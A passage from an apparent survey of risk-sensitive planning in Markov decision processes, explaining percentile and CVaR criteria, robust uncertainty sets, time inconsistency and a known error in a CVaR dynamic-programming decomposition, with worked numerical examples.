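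The guarantee is itself useful because, if it is too low, the people responsible can collect more data before they deploy anything. Delage and Mannor's *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* also proposes a way to explore efficiently when money, time or computation can be used to reduce the uncertainty.

### Why percentiles are hard to optimise

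Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019) observe that Bayesian methods use the full distribution of the unknown parameters and the decision-maker's attitude to risk, which often makes the problem harder to solve. For example, Delage and Mannor proved that optimising the percentile criterion is NP-hard in general, whether the transitions or the rewards are uncertain.

One difficulty with optimising a percentile is that the percentile of a sum is generally not the sum of the percentiles. Suppose a run passes through two states, and each contributes an independent, normally distributed amount with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 across models. The 5th percentile of each amount is 6.7, which makes 13.4 in total. But the 5th percentile of the sum is 15.3, because both amounts are unlikely to be low in the same model. Dynamic programming calculates the value of a run from the values of its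 parts, so it would give 13.4 instead of 15.3.

Benyamine and colleagues show that this obstacle is general. They consider risk measures that depend only on the distribution of returns and never prefer one return to another that is always higher. If the true model is unknown but fixed, only the worst case and the best case satisfy a Bellman equation over the original states. Every percentile strictly between them fails, as does CVaR over models. Worst-case planning is therefore the cautious criterion that fits the standard algorithm, which partly explains why it is so common.

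Even the plain average of a policy's value over models may not satisfy a Bellman equation. In one example, a machine earns 1 per period until it breaks down, γ is 0.5, and the chance of surviving each period is fixed but unknown, with a uniform distribution from 0 to 1. Averaged over models, the machine is worth 1.386, but one Bellman update of that value, using the average survival chance of 0.5, gives 1.347. The update is too low because a machine that has survived probably has a high survival chance, and the state "working" doesn't record how long it has lasted. Because the history of a run carries information about the model, a policy that ignores history may not be optimal for the percentile criterion.

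Delage and Mannor did find cases they could handle. When the transitions are known and the rewards have a joint Gaussian distribution, the expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights equal to how often the policy collects each one (after discounting). It is therefore Gaussian too, and its α-percentile is

average return − z · (standard deviation of the return over models)

where z is 1.645 for α = 5%. Maximising this is a second-order cone program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently.

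For uncertain transitions with a Dirichlet prior, they settled for maximising an approximation, which is the policy's value in the nominal model plus a correction for the spread of the posterior. In the machine example, the nominal model has a survival chance of one half and gives a value of 1.333. The correction raises this to 1.383, close to the true average of 1.386.

The level α doesn't appear in this objective. The objective approximates the average return, and optimising it is guaranteed to come close to the best percentile only when there is enough data. The error is at most proportional to 1/√(αN), where N is the number of observations of the least-tried action in any state. With plenty of data the posterior is narrow, so the average and the percentile favour nearly the same policies. Halving the bound takes four times as much data, and the bound is useless if any action in any state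 has never been tried. The method therefore helps least when data are scarce, which is when caution matters most. The approximate objective is also non-convex, although global search methods found useful policies in practice.

### The usual substitute

Most later work replaces the percentile with a robust MDP. The planner builds an uncertainty set that contains the true model with probability at least 1 − α, then finds the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem used a confidence region as the uncertainty set. A Bayesian planner uses a credible region, a set that holds a chosen share of the posterior probability.

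*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, by Behzadian, Russel, Petrik and Ho, gives a simple method. The planner draws many models from the posterior and averages them to get a nominal model. For each state and action, it then measures how far each drawn model lies from the average and picks a radius that includes nearly all of them. The resulting balls around the nominal probabilities together form a rectangular set that dynamic programming can handle.

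Each ball must have a very high probability of containing its part of the true model, because the set contains the true model only if every ball does so. The planner therefore divides the permitted failure probability α by the number of states times the number of actions. With 50 states, 5 actions and α = 5%, each ball may miss its part of the true model with a probability of only 0.02%. Behzadian and colleagues call this impractical for large problems.

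The true model is in the set with probability at least 1 − α, and when it is, the policy's return is at least the robust value, which is the worst return in the set. The policy's α-percentile therefore can't be lower than the robust value. It can be much higher, though, because the policy needn't do badly in the models outside the set. A ball excludes models that are far from its centre in any direction, including models in which the policy does unusually well.

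In the four-state example, Lobo, Cousins and colleagues built a ball from 100 posterior samples with α = 20%. The ball contains every set of probabilities whose absolute differences from the average add up to at most 0.277. The adversary can therefore move about 0.14 of probability onto the bad result, which brings q to roughly 0.18 and lowers the return to 0.025.

The paper gives the actual 20th percentile of the return as 0.17, which is slightly too high. Under a Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) posterior, the chance that q exceeds a value x is exactly (1 − x)²⁰. Setting this to 0.2 gives x = 0.077, so the 20th percentile of the return is 0.25 − 1.25 × 0.077, or about 0.153. The discrepancy may well be sampling error, and it makes little difference to the paper's point. By the same formula, q has only a 1.9% chance of exceeding 0.18, so the planner asked for 80% confidence but got a bound that holds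 with 98% probability.

Most of the excess comes from uncertainty that has no effect on the return. Across models, the standard deviation is 0.11 for the probability of the first good result and 0.045 for the probability of the bad result. The ball has to be wide enough to cover different splits between the two good results, even though both give a return of 0.25. The adversary can then use the whole width to make the bad result more likely.

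The loose bound matters when the planner has to choose between actions. If a sure return of 0.1 is available, the robust planner takes it over the risky action, for which the bound is only 0.025. Yet the risky action's expected return is higher than 0.1 in 92% of the models. It averages 0.19 across the models, and its 20th percentile, which is the planner's own standard of protection, is 0.15.

### Narrower sets and the number of states

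Behzadian and colleagues reduce this waste by changing the shape of the ball. They measure a set by its span, the difference between the highest and lowest values an action can have under the models in the set. They prove that the robust guarantee falls short of the best percentile by at most the largest span divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, a largest span of 0.2 allows a shortfall of up to 2.

They first solve the nominal problem to estimate which next states are valuable. They then adjust the set so that changing a next state's probability uses more of the budget when that state's value is far from the middle of the range. This narrows the set in the direction that affects the return. Finally, they recompute the radius to restore the required coverage. On the same four-state problem, their ordinary set gives a guarantee of −0.06 and the reshaped one gives 0.16, although the two have roughly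 the same volume. The 0.16 again slightly exceeds the exact percentile of 0.153, so the reshaped set probably covers a little less than the intended 80%.

A reshaped ball still has to contain most of the posterior, so its radius has to grow with the number of possible next states. With a lot of data, the posterior is approximately normal, and the 5th percentile of any one policy's return lies 1.64 standard deviations below the average, however many states there are. But a region that covers 95% of the models has to allow for errors in every direction at once, which requires a radius of 3.08 standard deviations with 5 next states and 8.15 with 50.

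Lobo, Cousins and colleagues, adapting a 2019 result by Gupta, prove that any credible region must therefore be too wide in at least one direction by a factor of

√(χ²) / z

where χ² is the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of states, and z is 1.64. (For other levels α, both numbers come from the 1 − α percentile.) The factor is about 1.9 for 5 states and 5 for 50, and it grows roughly like the square root of the number of states.

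This result applies in the limit of plentiful data, where both sets are small. As data accumulate, the ratio stays the same but the absolute difference shrinks. The region may also be too wide in a direction that doesn't matter for the chosen policy, which is how reshaping can help. The effect depends on how many next states an action can plausibly lead to, so it is much smaller in a large problem whose actions each have two or three possible results.

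### Taking the percentile inside the update

Lobo, Cousins and colleagues avoid building a set at all. Their VaR Bellman update takes a percentile where the robust update takes a minimum:

v(s) ← max over a of VaR_β [ Σ p̃(s′) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γ·v(s′) ) ]

The planner draws, say, 1,000 models from the posterior. For each state and action, it computes the action's value under every model, sorts the results and takes the value at level β. In each state, it chooses the action with the highest such percentile. It repeats the calculation for all states until the values settle, as with the robust update. If the posterior is normal, the percentile is the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation, so the planner doesn't need to sort.

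In the four-state example this gives the exact answer, because there is only one uncertain step. The update is equivalent to a robust MDP whose uncertainty set, for each action, contains every model under which the action's value is at or above the percentile. This set changes with the values v, so the update never has to protect against errors that don't affect those values.

With many states, the planner can't just set β = α. Suppose a run passes through 50 states, and in each there is an independent 4% chance that the true probabilities are disastrous. At β = 5% the update ignores all 50 risks, yet there is an 87% chance that at least one is real. Setting β to α divided by the number of states, here 0.1%, corrects this. With probability at least 95%, the percentile is then not too optimistic in any state, which makes the computed value a valid lower bound everywhere. But estimating a 0.1%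 percentile takes well over 1,000 sampled models.

The correction restores much of the caution that the update was meant to remove. For instance, an undiscounted problem could have 50 independent states like the two in the earlier example, each contributing an average of 10 with a standard deviation of 2.

| Calculation | Value of the run |
|---|---|
| Average over models | 500 |
| True 5th percentile of the total | 477 |
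| 5th percentile taken in each state | 336 |
| 0.1% percentile taken in each state (the corrected level) | 191 |

The corrected bound is about 13 times as far below the average as the true percentile is, because it protects against a model in which all 50 states are at their 0.1% percentile at once. Lobo, Cousins and colleagues prove that the gap between their bound and the best percentile disappears as the data grow, but it closes slowly in a problem like this one.

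*Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about step-by-step percentiles for an agent that is still learning. Maximising the nested, step-by-step percentile at a suitably adjusted level gives a conservative substitute for the percentile of the whole return.

The update also does not help when one unknown quantity affects several states, which its designers name as its main limitation. The umbrella and sun-hat trader from the previous section expects a total of 1 whatever the chance of rain, so every percentile of her expected total is also 1. A rectangular set gives her a worst case of 0.4. If she considers every chance of rain between 0.2 and 0.8 equally likely, the corrected update at α = 5% raises that figure to only 0.43.

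### What the experiments found

How much this matters in practice depends on whether loose bounds lead to bad policies. Lobo, Cousins and colleagues tested this on three kinds of problem. Riverswim is a benchmark with 5 states, in which a swimmer tries to reach the far end of a river. The inventory problem has 30 stock levels and 30 possible orders. In the pest-control problem, a land manager chooses among 5 control measures for a population with 50 possible sizes. They ran this last problem with both a smaller and a larger number of posterior samples.

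They drew models from the posterior and split them into training and test models. Each method computed policies from random selections of 80% of the training models. The table gives the 5th percentile of each method's expected return over the test models, so it measures the protection the policies delivered, not the bound the planner could prove. L1 balls limit the total change in the probabilities, and L∞ balls limit the largest single change.

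| Method (α = 5%) | Riverswim | Inventory | Pests, fewer samples | Pests, more samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR update | 68.5 | 458 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| VaR update, normal approximation | 67.3 | 453 | −4,006 | −4,570 |
| Credible set, weighted L1 | 67.9 | 454 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Credible set, unweighted L1 | 67.3 | 370 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Credible set, unweighted L∞ | 67.3 | 199 | −7,909 | −9,034 |
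| Soft-robust (average over models) | 61.8 | 461 | −3,647 | −6,933 |
| Naive Hoeffding set | 51.5 | 0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |

The Hoeffding set comes from a general inequality that needs no prior, and it is very wide unless there is a lot of data. On the inventory problem it produced a return of 0, the same as never ordering anything, while other policies earned over 450 in 95% of the models. Its policy was over-cautious because the caution gave no extra protection at this level. The policies from the unweighted credible sets were also over-cautious, since they did worse on the very percentile they were supposed to protect.

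The evidence that the VaR update beats a good credible set is weaker. On inventory, the VaR update scored 458 and the weighted L1 set 454, a difference of less than 1%. On Riverswim, the two methods were indistinguishable, with the VaR update scoring 68.5 ± 5.1 (95% interval) and three of the four credible sets scoring 67.27. The differences were larger on pest control, where the VaR update beat the best credible set by about 830 with more samples and 2,190 with fewer, although the credible set's result with fewer samples was uncertain by more than 1,000.

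The results for the soft-robust method, which Lobo, Cousins and colleagues describe as maximising the average over models, are more useful for judging whether caution helps at all. The method had the best 5th percentile on inventory, so a planner gained nothing there from targeting the percentile. But its 5th percentile was 2,356 worse than the VaR update's on the larger pest problem, and it was also worse on Riverswim.

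At α = 30%, however, the soft-robust method had a better 30th percentile than the VaR update on Riverswim and pest control. The VaR update was probably still too cautious at that level, because a method designed to maximise the 30th percentile should not do worse on that measure than one that maximises the average. Lobo, Cousins and colleagues attribute the result to the lower level of robustness required, and point out that the soft-robust method offers no probabilistic guarantee.

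These scores all depend on the posterior being right, because the test models came from the same posterior as the training models. If the prior is badly wrong, the true model may lie where a narrow set gives no protection, and some of the width of the older sets could be useful. The experiment can't show how often that happens.

Behzadian and colleagues measured the guarantees instead, including on a machine-replacement problem from Delage and Mannor with 10 states of wear and two repair actions. They expressed each guarantee's shortfall as a fraction of the nominal return. With α = 5%, the shortfall was 1.56 for both the unweighted L1 and L∞ sets, and 0.41 and 0.39 for the reshaped ones. For an operator who expects a cost of 100, the unweighted sets guarantee only that the expected cost will stay below 256, while the reshaped sets lower that bound to about 140. Behzadian and colleagues did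 not run Delage and Mannor's own algorithm for comparison because it doesn't work with general posteriors.

Across five problems, reshaping the sets cut the shortfall by a geometric mean factor of 2.8, or 1.6 when the sets were built without a prior. Inventory was the exception. Its shortfall fell only from 0.97 to 0.90, so even the better L1 set could guarantee just a tenth of the nominal return. Yet on the very similar inventory problem in the table above, a weighted L1 set produced a policy within 1% of the VaR update's. A planner could therefore have done well by using the bound only to decide how much to order, but would have been badly misled by using it to decide whether to open the shop.

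### What a percentile leaves out

A percentile ignores how bad the cases below it are, so a planner who optimises it exactly may not be cautious enough. The choice of plan can depend on whether a small, poorly known probability is just above or just below the chosen level. Suppose plan A returns 100 in the good model and 90 in the bad one, while plan B returns 101 and −10,000. At α = 5%, plan B has the better percentile if the bad model has a probability of 4%, but plan A does if that probability is 6%.

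Optimising a percentile can also discourage hedging. Suppose a farmer can plant one new crop or split the land equally between two. Each crop has an independent 4% chance of being unsuited to the soil. The farm earns 100 if everything planted is suitable, and land planted with an unsuitable crop earns nothing. With one crop, the 5th percentile of earnings is 100 because the chance of failure is only 4%. With two, the chance that at least one fails is 7.8%, so the 5th percentile drops to 50. Maximising the 5th percentile therefore means planting only one crop, even though average earnings are 96 either way and splitting cuts the risk of total failure from 4% to 0.16%. CVaR over models favours splitting, because average earnings in the worst 5% of cases are 48 with two crops and 20 with one.

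Ignoring everything worse than the chosen percentile also matters for computation. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* describes 2012 work by Chen and Bowling on criteria that take a weighted average over all the percentiles. They proved that such a criterion is tractable to approximate if its weights never increase from worse percentiles to better ones and satisfy a smoothness condition. The worst case and CVaR can both take this form, but the percentile criterion can't, because it puts all its weight on one percentile and none on anything worse.

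Their practical version, k-of-N, draws N models from the posterior, finds the k in which the policy does worst, and scores the policy on one of these at random. Taking the worst 5 of 100 approximates CVaR over models at α = 5%. When the transition probabilities are uncertain, though, the computation is efficient only for runs of a fixed, short length, because the best policy may depend on the whole history and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run.

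## What does a CVaR criterion optimise in a sequential problem?

The most common CVaR criterion for MDPs is static CVaR, which applies CVaR once, to the return of the whole run. It assumes that the planner knows the model, and it accounts only for randomness in outcomes.

A poor reward at one step therefore matters only if the whole run is among the worst. Two runs can reach the same state, one after good rewards and the other after bad ones, and the best action may differ between them. A policy that depends only on the current state can't treat the two runs differently, and neither can ordinary dynamic programming.

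### Fixing a target

The solution to this problem starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's target formula, given in the first section. The score of a target b is b minus 1/α times the expected amount by which the return falls below b, and CVaR is the highest score over all targets.

The planner also maximises over policies, and the order of the two maximisations doesn't matter. So it can fix a target, find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall below that target, and then compare targets.

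Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, showed that the problem with a fixed target is an ordinary MDP, provided the state also records how much of the target remains. After a reward r, the remaining target changes to

b ← (b − r) / γ

Dividing by γ accounts for the discounting of later rewards. The agent receives no reward along the way, and at the end it receives a penalty equal to the remaining target, discounted back to the start. Bäuerle and Ott work with costs, so their version tracks a threshold beyond which costs matter. They proved that the planner needs no information about the past beyond the current state and this threshold. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion* (2022) lists later extensions of the technique to continuous time and unbounded costs.

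The drawback is that the remaining target can take many values. If each of 20 steps pays 0 or 1, there are 21 possible totals without discounting, but more than a million with γ = 0.9. In practice, a planner has to round the remaining target to a grid.

### A two-step example

Suppose α = 0.5 and there is no discounting. The first step gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a certain reward of 4 and a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise.

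The choice after a first 0 is the one that matters, because a run that starts with 10 totals at least 10 whatever the agent does next. If the agent takes the sure 4 after a first 0, the worst half of the runs all total 4. If it gambles, 20% of all runs total 0 and another 30% total 10, so the worst half average

(0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = 6

The gamble is therefore better, by 6 to 4. The method with a fixed target gives the same answer:

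| Target b | Best action after a first 0 | Target minus expected shortfall / α |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Sure 4 | 2 |
| 4 | Sure 4 | 4 |
| 6 | Sure 4 | 4 |
| 8 | Gamble | 4.8 |
| 10 | Gamble | 6 |
| 16 | Gamble | 4 |

The planner has to search the whole range of targets because the score stays at 4 for all targets between 4 and about 6.7. A search that started low and ended when the score stopped rising would choose the wrong policy.

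The criterion favours the gamble because, with a target of 10, an agent that has received 0 still needs 10, which is the most it can get. Every possible result is then at or below the remaining target, so minimising the expected shortfall is the same as maximising the expected reward, and the gamble's expected 6 beats the sure 4. The same holds generally for costs in Bäuerle and Ott's analysis, where the planner minimises the expected remaining cost once a run has passed the threshold. An agent that has already met its target has no shortfall to avoid, so if rewards are never negative, all its actions score the same. Static CVaR produces caution only when the agent could still either reach the target or miss it.

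The indifference after a good start can waste reward. In the example, an agent that has received 10 can take the sure 4 or the gamble without changing the CVaR, but always taking the sure 4 there lowers the average return from 11 to 10. In a similar case from Bäuerle and Ott, one of the policies with the best CVaR over two periods loses 0.5 in the last period although another available action loses nothing. The waste occurs only in the luckier half of the runs. The planner can remove this dominated kind of over-caution by breaking ties in favour of the higher average return.

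### Changing the plan halfway

Now suppose the first step has paid 0, and the agent recomputes its policy with the same α = 0.5, counting only what is still to come. The sure action is worth 4. The worst half of the gamble's results consists of the 40% that pay 0 and another 10% that pay 10, so its CVaR is

(0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 10) / 0.5 = 2

The agent now prefers the sure 4, although it originally planned to gamble. This is called time inconsistency. A plan that was optimal at the start stops being optimal, by the same criterion, after an event that the plan already accounted for.

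An agent that recomputes its policy in this way is too cautious by its original standard. The CVaR of the whole run falls from 6 to 4, and the average return falls by 1 because the agent gives up an expected return of 2 in half of the runs.

Whether the agent should stick to the original plan depends on what the decision-maker cares about. The plan makes sense for an investor who will live on the total, since the total includes the first result. It is harder to defend for a patient whose first treatment has failed. Under the plan, this patient would get the riskier second treatment because they are already in the unlucky half, and few doctors would want to give that reason.

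The plan can also depend on events that can no longer happen. If the lucky first payment were 1 instead of 10, the best plan would take the sure 4 after a first 0, with a CVaR of 4, while the best plan that gambled there would have a CVaR of only 3. The agent's position after a 0 is the same as before, but the runs that started well are no longer safely outside the worst half. Bäuerle and Ott cite a 2009 paper by Shapiro that defines time consistency as the absence of this dependence and shows that CVaR is not time consistent.

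Bäuerle and Ott suggest that the original plan can be seen as consistent if the decision-maker expresses her attitude to risk as a target instead of a level α. The agent then only has to subtract each reward from that target. After a first reward of 0, it still needs 10 and still gambles. The decision-maker never has a reason to revise the policy, but she has to accept that her caution at any moment depends on the rewards received so far.

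A different solution is nested CVaR, which applies CVaR again at every step to the value of what follows. In the example, the sure 4 is the better action after either first result, so the two branches are worth 4 and 14, and the CVaR of those two values is 4. The agent never departs from its original plan, and ordinary dynamic programming works, but the caution compounds with each step. Suppose ten fair coin tosses each pay 0 or 10. The average total is 50, and the worst half of the totals average about 38. The nested CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0, because the worst half of each toss's outcomes is the 0, although the chance of ten zeros is less than one in a thousand.

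Tossing all ten coins at once would also give a nested CVaR of about 38, since there would be only one step. Nested CVaR therefore depends on when the agent learns the results as well as on how likely they are. Grand-Clément treats this as one of the main problems with nested criteria and reports that little can be done about it. Under fairly general assumptions, the mean and the worst case are the only coherent risk measures (a standard class that includes CVaR) that are consistent over time and depend only on the distribution of the return.

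### Tracking the level instead of the reward

In the two-step example, a first 0 puts the run in the worst half, so everything that happens afterwards counts. A first 10 puts it in the better half, so nothing afterwards does. One could say that the level α has changed from 0.5 to 1 in the first case and to 0 in the second. Pflug and Pichler turned this idea into a general formula. Writing β(s′) for the level in next state s′,

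CVaR_α(X) = min over β of Σ P(s′) · (β(s′)/α) · CVaR_β(s′)(X given s′)

where the levels lie between 0 and 1 and average α over the next states. The minimum finds the worst runs by deciding what fraction of the runs through each next state to include.

Chow and colleagues built a planning algorithm on this formula in 2015. Its state consists of the original state and the current level. For each pair, the algorithm picks the action with the best value, assuming the worst division of the level among the next states, and repeats this until the values settle. Because the level is continuous, they calculate values on a grid of levels and interpolate between them. A level always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easier to put on a grid than an accumulated reward. One calculation was also supposed to give the best policy for every starting level. They presented theorems to show that the method was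 optimal apart from the interpolation error, and other researchers adopted it widely, including for planning the movements of automated vehicles.

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the theorems are wrong. The formula is correct for a fixed policy that doesn't depend on the level, but not when the algorithm uses it to choose a policy.

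In the counterexample, α is 0.5 and the run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 otherwise. The worst half of the runs can come from the two states in any proportion, and the table lists the value of each action for three of these proportions.

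| Share of the worst half that comes from state 1 | Sure 0 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | −14 |
| 60% | 4 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 40 |

The CVaR of a policy is the lowest number in its column, which is 0 for the sure action and −14 for the gamble. No other share gives a lower value for either action, so the best policy is the sure action. The algorithm instead takes the higher number in each row and then the lowest of those, which is 4. This assumes the agent can take the sure 0 when the share is low and the gamble when the share is high. But the agent has to choose one action in state 1, and that choice determines the share, so no policy achieves a CVaR of 4.

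A finer grid doesn't help, because the error comes from the order of the maximum and the minimum. The method can choose a bad policy as well as compute a wrong value. In a second example, with three actions and the same α, it chooses an action that it values at 100 but whose true CVaR is 0, while another action would have given 50. Hau and colleagues show that the loss can be arbitrarily large and can occur at any level strictly between 0 and 1.

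Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain what goes wrong in that second example. The algorithm keeps the level at 0.5 in the state where the choice arises and selects an action suited to that level. Once the agent takes that action, all of the worst runs pass through that state, so the level there should have been 1. But at level 1 the same policy would have taken a different action. No assignment of levels is consistent with both the policy's actions and its actual worst runs.

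They prove that in such cases the calculated value is always too high. A planner who uses the method may therefore believe that a policy is safer than it is, which is the opposite of the usual complaint about cautious objectives.

Godbout and Durand also rule out a single policy that is optimal for all starting levels, at least among policies that don't randomise. In the same example, the best plans for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state at the same level of 0.5, but each needs a different action there. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each starting level, as methods that track the reward already do. The error doesn't affect those methods, because they only swap two maximisations. It also doesn't affect methods that optimise a percentile of the return over runs. The percentile's formula takes a maximum over levels where CVaR's takes a minimum, and Hau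 and colleagues prove that a planner can optimise the percentile exactly by tracking the level.

### When the model is uncertain too

Everything so far takes the model as given. If the model is estimated from limited data, a planner can still optimise static CVaR in the nominal model, but this protects only against unfavourable random outcomes under that model. There are two ways to account for model uncertainty, and they behave differently.

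One approach is to apply CVaR to the distribution of a policy's expected return over models drawn from a posterior. *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (2019) studies this criterion with costs instead of returns. Chen and Bowling's k-of-N objectives, from the previous section, approximate it by scoring a policy on the k worst of N sampled models.

Sampling fewer models saves computation but makes a k-of-N objective less cautious, even when k/N stays the same. Take the risky action from the first section, with an expected return of 9 in the good model and 4 in the bad one, which has probability 0.1. Its 20% CVaR over models is 6.5. The average score is 6.95 using the worst 1 of 5 sampled models, 6.71 using the worst 2 of 10, and almost exactly 6.5 using the worst 20 of 100. With five samples, there is a 59% chance that none of them is the bad model. The bias is always towards less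 caution, because the worst cases in a small sample are on average less extreme than those in the full distribution.

The other way is to apply CVaR to the return of individual runs, with the model drawn from the posterior at the start of each run. The table compares the criteria for an agent that always takes the risky action, either once or 100 times with the same unknown model. In the nominal model, the action has its average success rate of 85%.

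| Criterion (α = 20%) | Uncertainty it covers | One try | Average of 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR over runs in the nominal model | Chance | 2.5 | about 8.0 |
| CVaR of expected return over models | Model uncertainty | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| CVaR over runs, model drawn from the posterior | Both | 2.5 | about 6.2 |

CVaR over models does not account for the bad luck that dominates a single try. Over 100 tries, CVaR in the nominal model looks reassuring, at 8.0, because it excludes the one-in-ten possibility that the agent will average about 4. Only the last criterion gives a sensible figure in both columns.

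The criteria also differ in whether tossing a coin can improve an agent's score. Suppose one of two levers returns 10, the other returns 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The agent gets one pull. Under CVaR over models at α = 0.5, choosing the left lever scores 0, since its expected return is 0 in the worse model. Tossing a coin scores 5, since the expected return is then 5 whichever lever is good. Under CVaR over runs, both score 0, because half of the runs return 0 either way, so the coin doesn't make a single pull any safer. Hau and colleagues note that randomising never improves CVaR over runs, since a random policy is a mixture of fixed ones and its CVaR can't exceed that of the best of them.

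*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) optimises CVaR over runs in which the model is drawn from a posterior. The state in its Bayes-adaptive MDP includes the agent's beliefs, so the planner can account for what the agent will learn. In the repeated example, an agent with enough tries can take the risky action until it can tell from its results which model is true, then switch to the safe 5 if it is the bad one. Its average per try approaches 9 in the good model and 5 in the bad one, and the 20% CVaR approaches 7, compared with 6.5 for an agent that never switches. An agent that can switch can therefore be less cautious than one with a fixed policy.

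This makes the problem much larger, because the number of possible beliefs grows quickly with the length of the run. Rigter and colleagues recast the problem as a game between the agent and an opponent that makes bad transitions more likely. They solve the game approximately with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures. Bayesian optimisation limits how many of those futures the search has to examine. In their experiments, this method clearly outperformed the alternatives they tried.

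However, Hau and colleagues list this method among those that adopted Chow and colleagues' decomposition without a proof that it carries over. More computation therefore isn't guaranteed to produce the best policy. The method still has a measured advantage over the alternatives, but it is safer to check the chosen policy's CVaR by simulating that policy than to trust the value the planner reports.

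## Is optimising CVaR the same as being robust to model errors?

In the game that Rigter and colleagues solve, an opponent makes bad transitions more likely. The game is possible because CVaR can also be written as the lowest expected return over a set of altered probabilities. A risk-averse planner who trusts the model therefore judges a policy exactly as a risk-neutral planner who fears certain model errors would. How useful this is depends on the errors, which are very different for static and nested CVaR. In neither case does the set of errors depend on how much data the planner has.

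### CVaR as a worst case over probabilities

Suppose an adversary may change the probability of every run that a policy could produce. The new probabilities must add up to 1, and no run may become more than 1/α times as likely as before. Writing P for the original probabilities and Q for the new ones,

CVaR_α(X) = min over Q of E_Q(X), where Q(run) ≤ P(run)/α for every run

This is the dual form of CVaR. The adversary's best plan is to multiply the probability of each run by 1/α, starting with the lowest return and working up, until the new probabilities add up to 1. This happens when the original probabilities of those runs add up to α. All the better runs get a probability of 0, so the new expected return is the average return over the worst fraction α of runs.

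The target formula from the first section gives a short proof that the adversary can't do any better. A return is never less than a target b minus the shortfall below b, and Q is never more than P/α, so

E_Q(X) ≥ b − E_Q(max(b − X, 0)) ≥ b − E_P(max(b − X, 0))/α

The highest value of the right-hand side over all targets is CVaR, and no permitted Q can bring the expected return below it.

When the two models are pooled, the risky action from the first section pays 0 with probability 0.15 and 10 otherwise. At α = 20%, the adversary may multiply probabilities by up to 5. It raises the probability of 0 to 0.75 and leaves 0.25 for the payoff of 10, so the expected payoff is 2.5, the same as before.

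Every coherent risk measure, not only CVaR, is the lowest expected return over some set of distributions, a standard theorem that Grand-Clément gives. A risk measure is coherent if it meets four conditions. A return that is never lower must not score lower. Adding a sure amount to the return must add the same amount to the score. Doubling the return must double the score. Finally, a weighted average of two returns must score at least as high as the same weighted average of their scores, so that diversifying never hurts. The cap of 1/α on each run distinguishes CVaR from the other coherent measures.

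### One budget for the whole run

The adversary in a robust MDP changes transition probabilities, whereas the one above changes the probabilities of whole runs. Chow and colleagues showed how to get from one to the other. The probability of a run is the product of its transition probabilities. If the adversary multiplies the transition at step t by δ_t, it multiplies the probability of the run by all of these factors together, and the cap becomes

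δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ 1/α for every possible run

All the steps of a run therefore share a single budget. With α = 0.1, an adversary that makes a bad first transition ten times as likely uses up the whole budget and cannot change the probabilities of later transitions in that run. Chow and colleagues therefore regarded CVaR as a unified framework for handling both random costs and model errors.

The budget can also grow during a run. Suppose a fair coin is tossed twice, each tails adds a loss of 1, and α = 0.75, so the budget is a factor of 4/3. The worst 75% of runs are the three, out of four equally likely ones, that contain at least one tail, and their average loss is (2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 4/3. To produce that expected loss, the adversary raises the chance of tails on the first toss from 1/2 to 2/3, which is a factor of 4/3. If the first toss is tails, the remaining budget is a factor of 1, so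 the second toss stays fair. If it is heads, whose probability was multiplied by 2/3, the budget grows to (4/3)/(2/3) = 2, and the adversary uses it to make tails certain on the second toss.

The second coin's chance of tails thus depends on how the first one landed, even if the process returns to the same state between the tosses. An adversary that had to pick a single probability for the second toss could raise the expected loss only to 7/6. Chow and colleagues let each multiplier depend only on the time and the two states it connects, which isn't enough in this example. Grand-Clément lets the altered probabilities depend on the whole history, which makes the equality hold in general.

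In robust MDP terms, the uncertainty set for static CVaR is non-rectangular and history-dependent, because the adversary's options in one state depend on what it has already done in others. The level that Chow and colleagues' planning algorithm tracks records the adversary's remaining budget. After tails, the remaining factor is 1 and the level is 1, and after heads, the factor is 2 and the level is 0.5. Hau and colleagues found an error in that algorithm, but it doesn't affect the equality, because the equality concerns a fixed policy.

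### A fresh budget at every step

Nested CVaR gives the adversary a new factor of 1/α at each step, whatever it has done before. Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proved that this is the same problem as a robust MDP in which the permitted transition probabilities for each state and action are those with

p(s′) ≤ p₀(s′)/α for every next state s′

where p₀ is the nominal model. The proof applies the dual form to a single step. The CVaR of the next state's value is the lowest expected value over this set, so the nested calculation and the robust Bellman update are the same calculation, and they recommend the same action in every state. The set is sa-rectangular because the limit for one state and action doesn't involve any other.

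Osogami presented this partly as a way to understand nested measures, whose recursive definition is hard to interpret. It is at least as informative about robust models. Grand-Clément gives similar results for other coherent measures. For instance, a rectangular set that limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the nominal model to r at each step corresponds to a nested entropic value at risk at level e^(−r). A planner who uses such a set is, perhaps unintentionally, applying a risk measure at every step to a quantity that already includes one.

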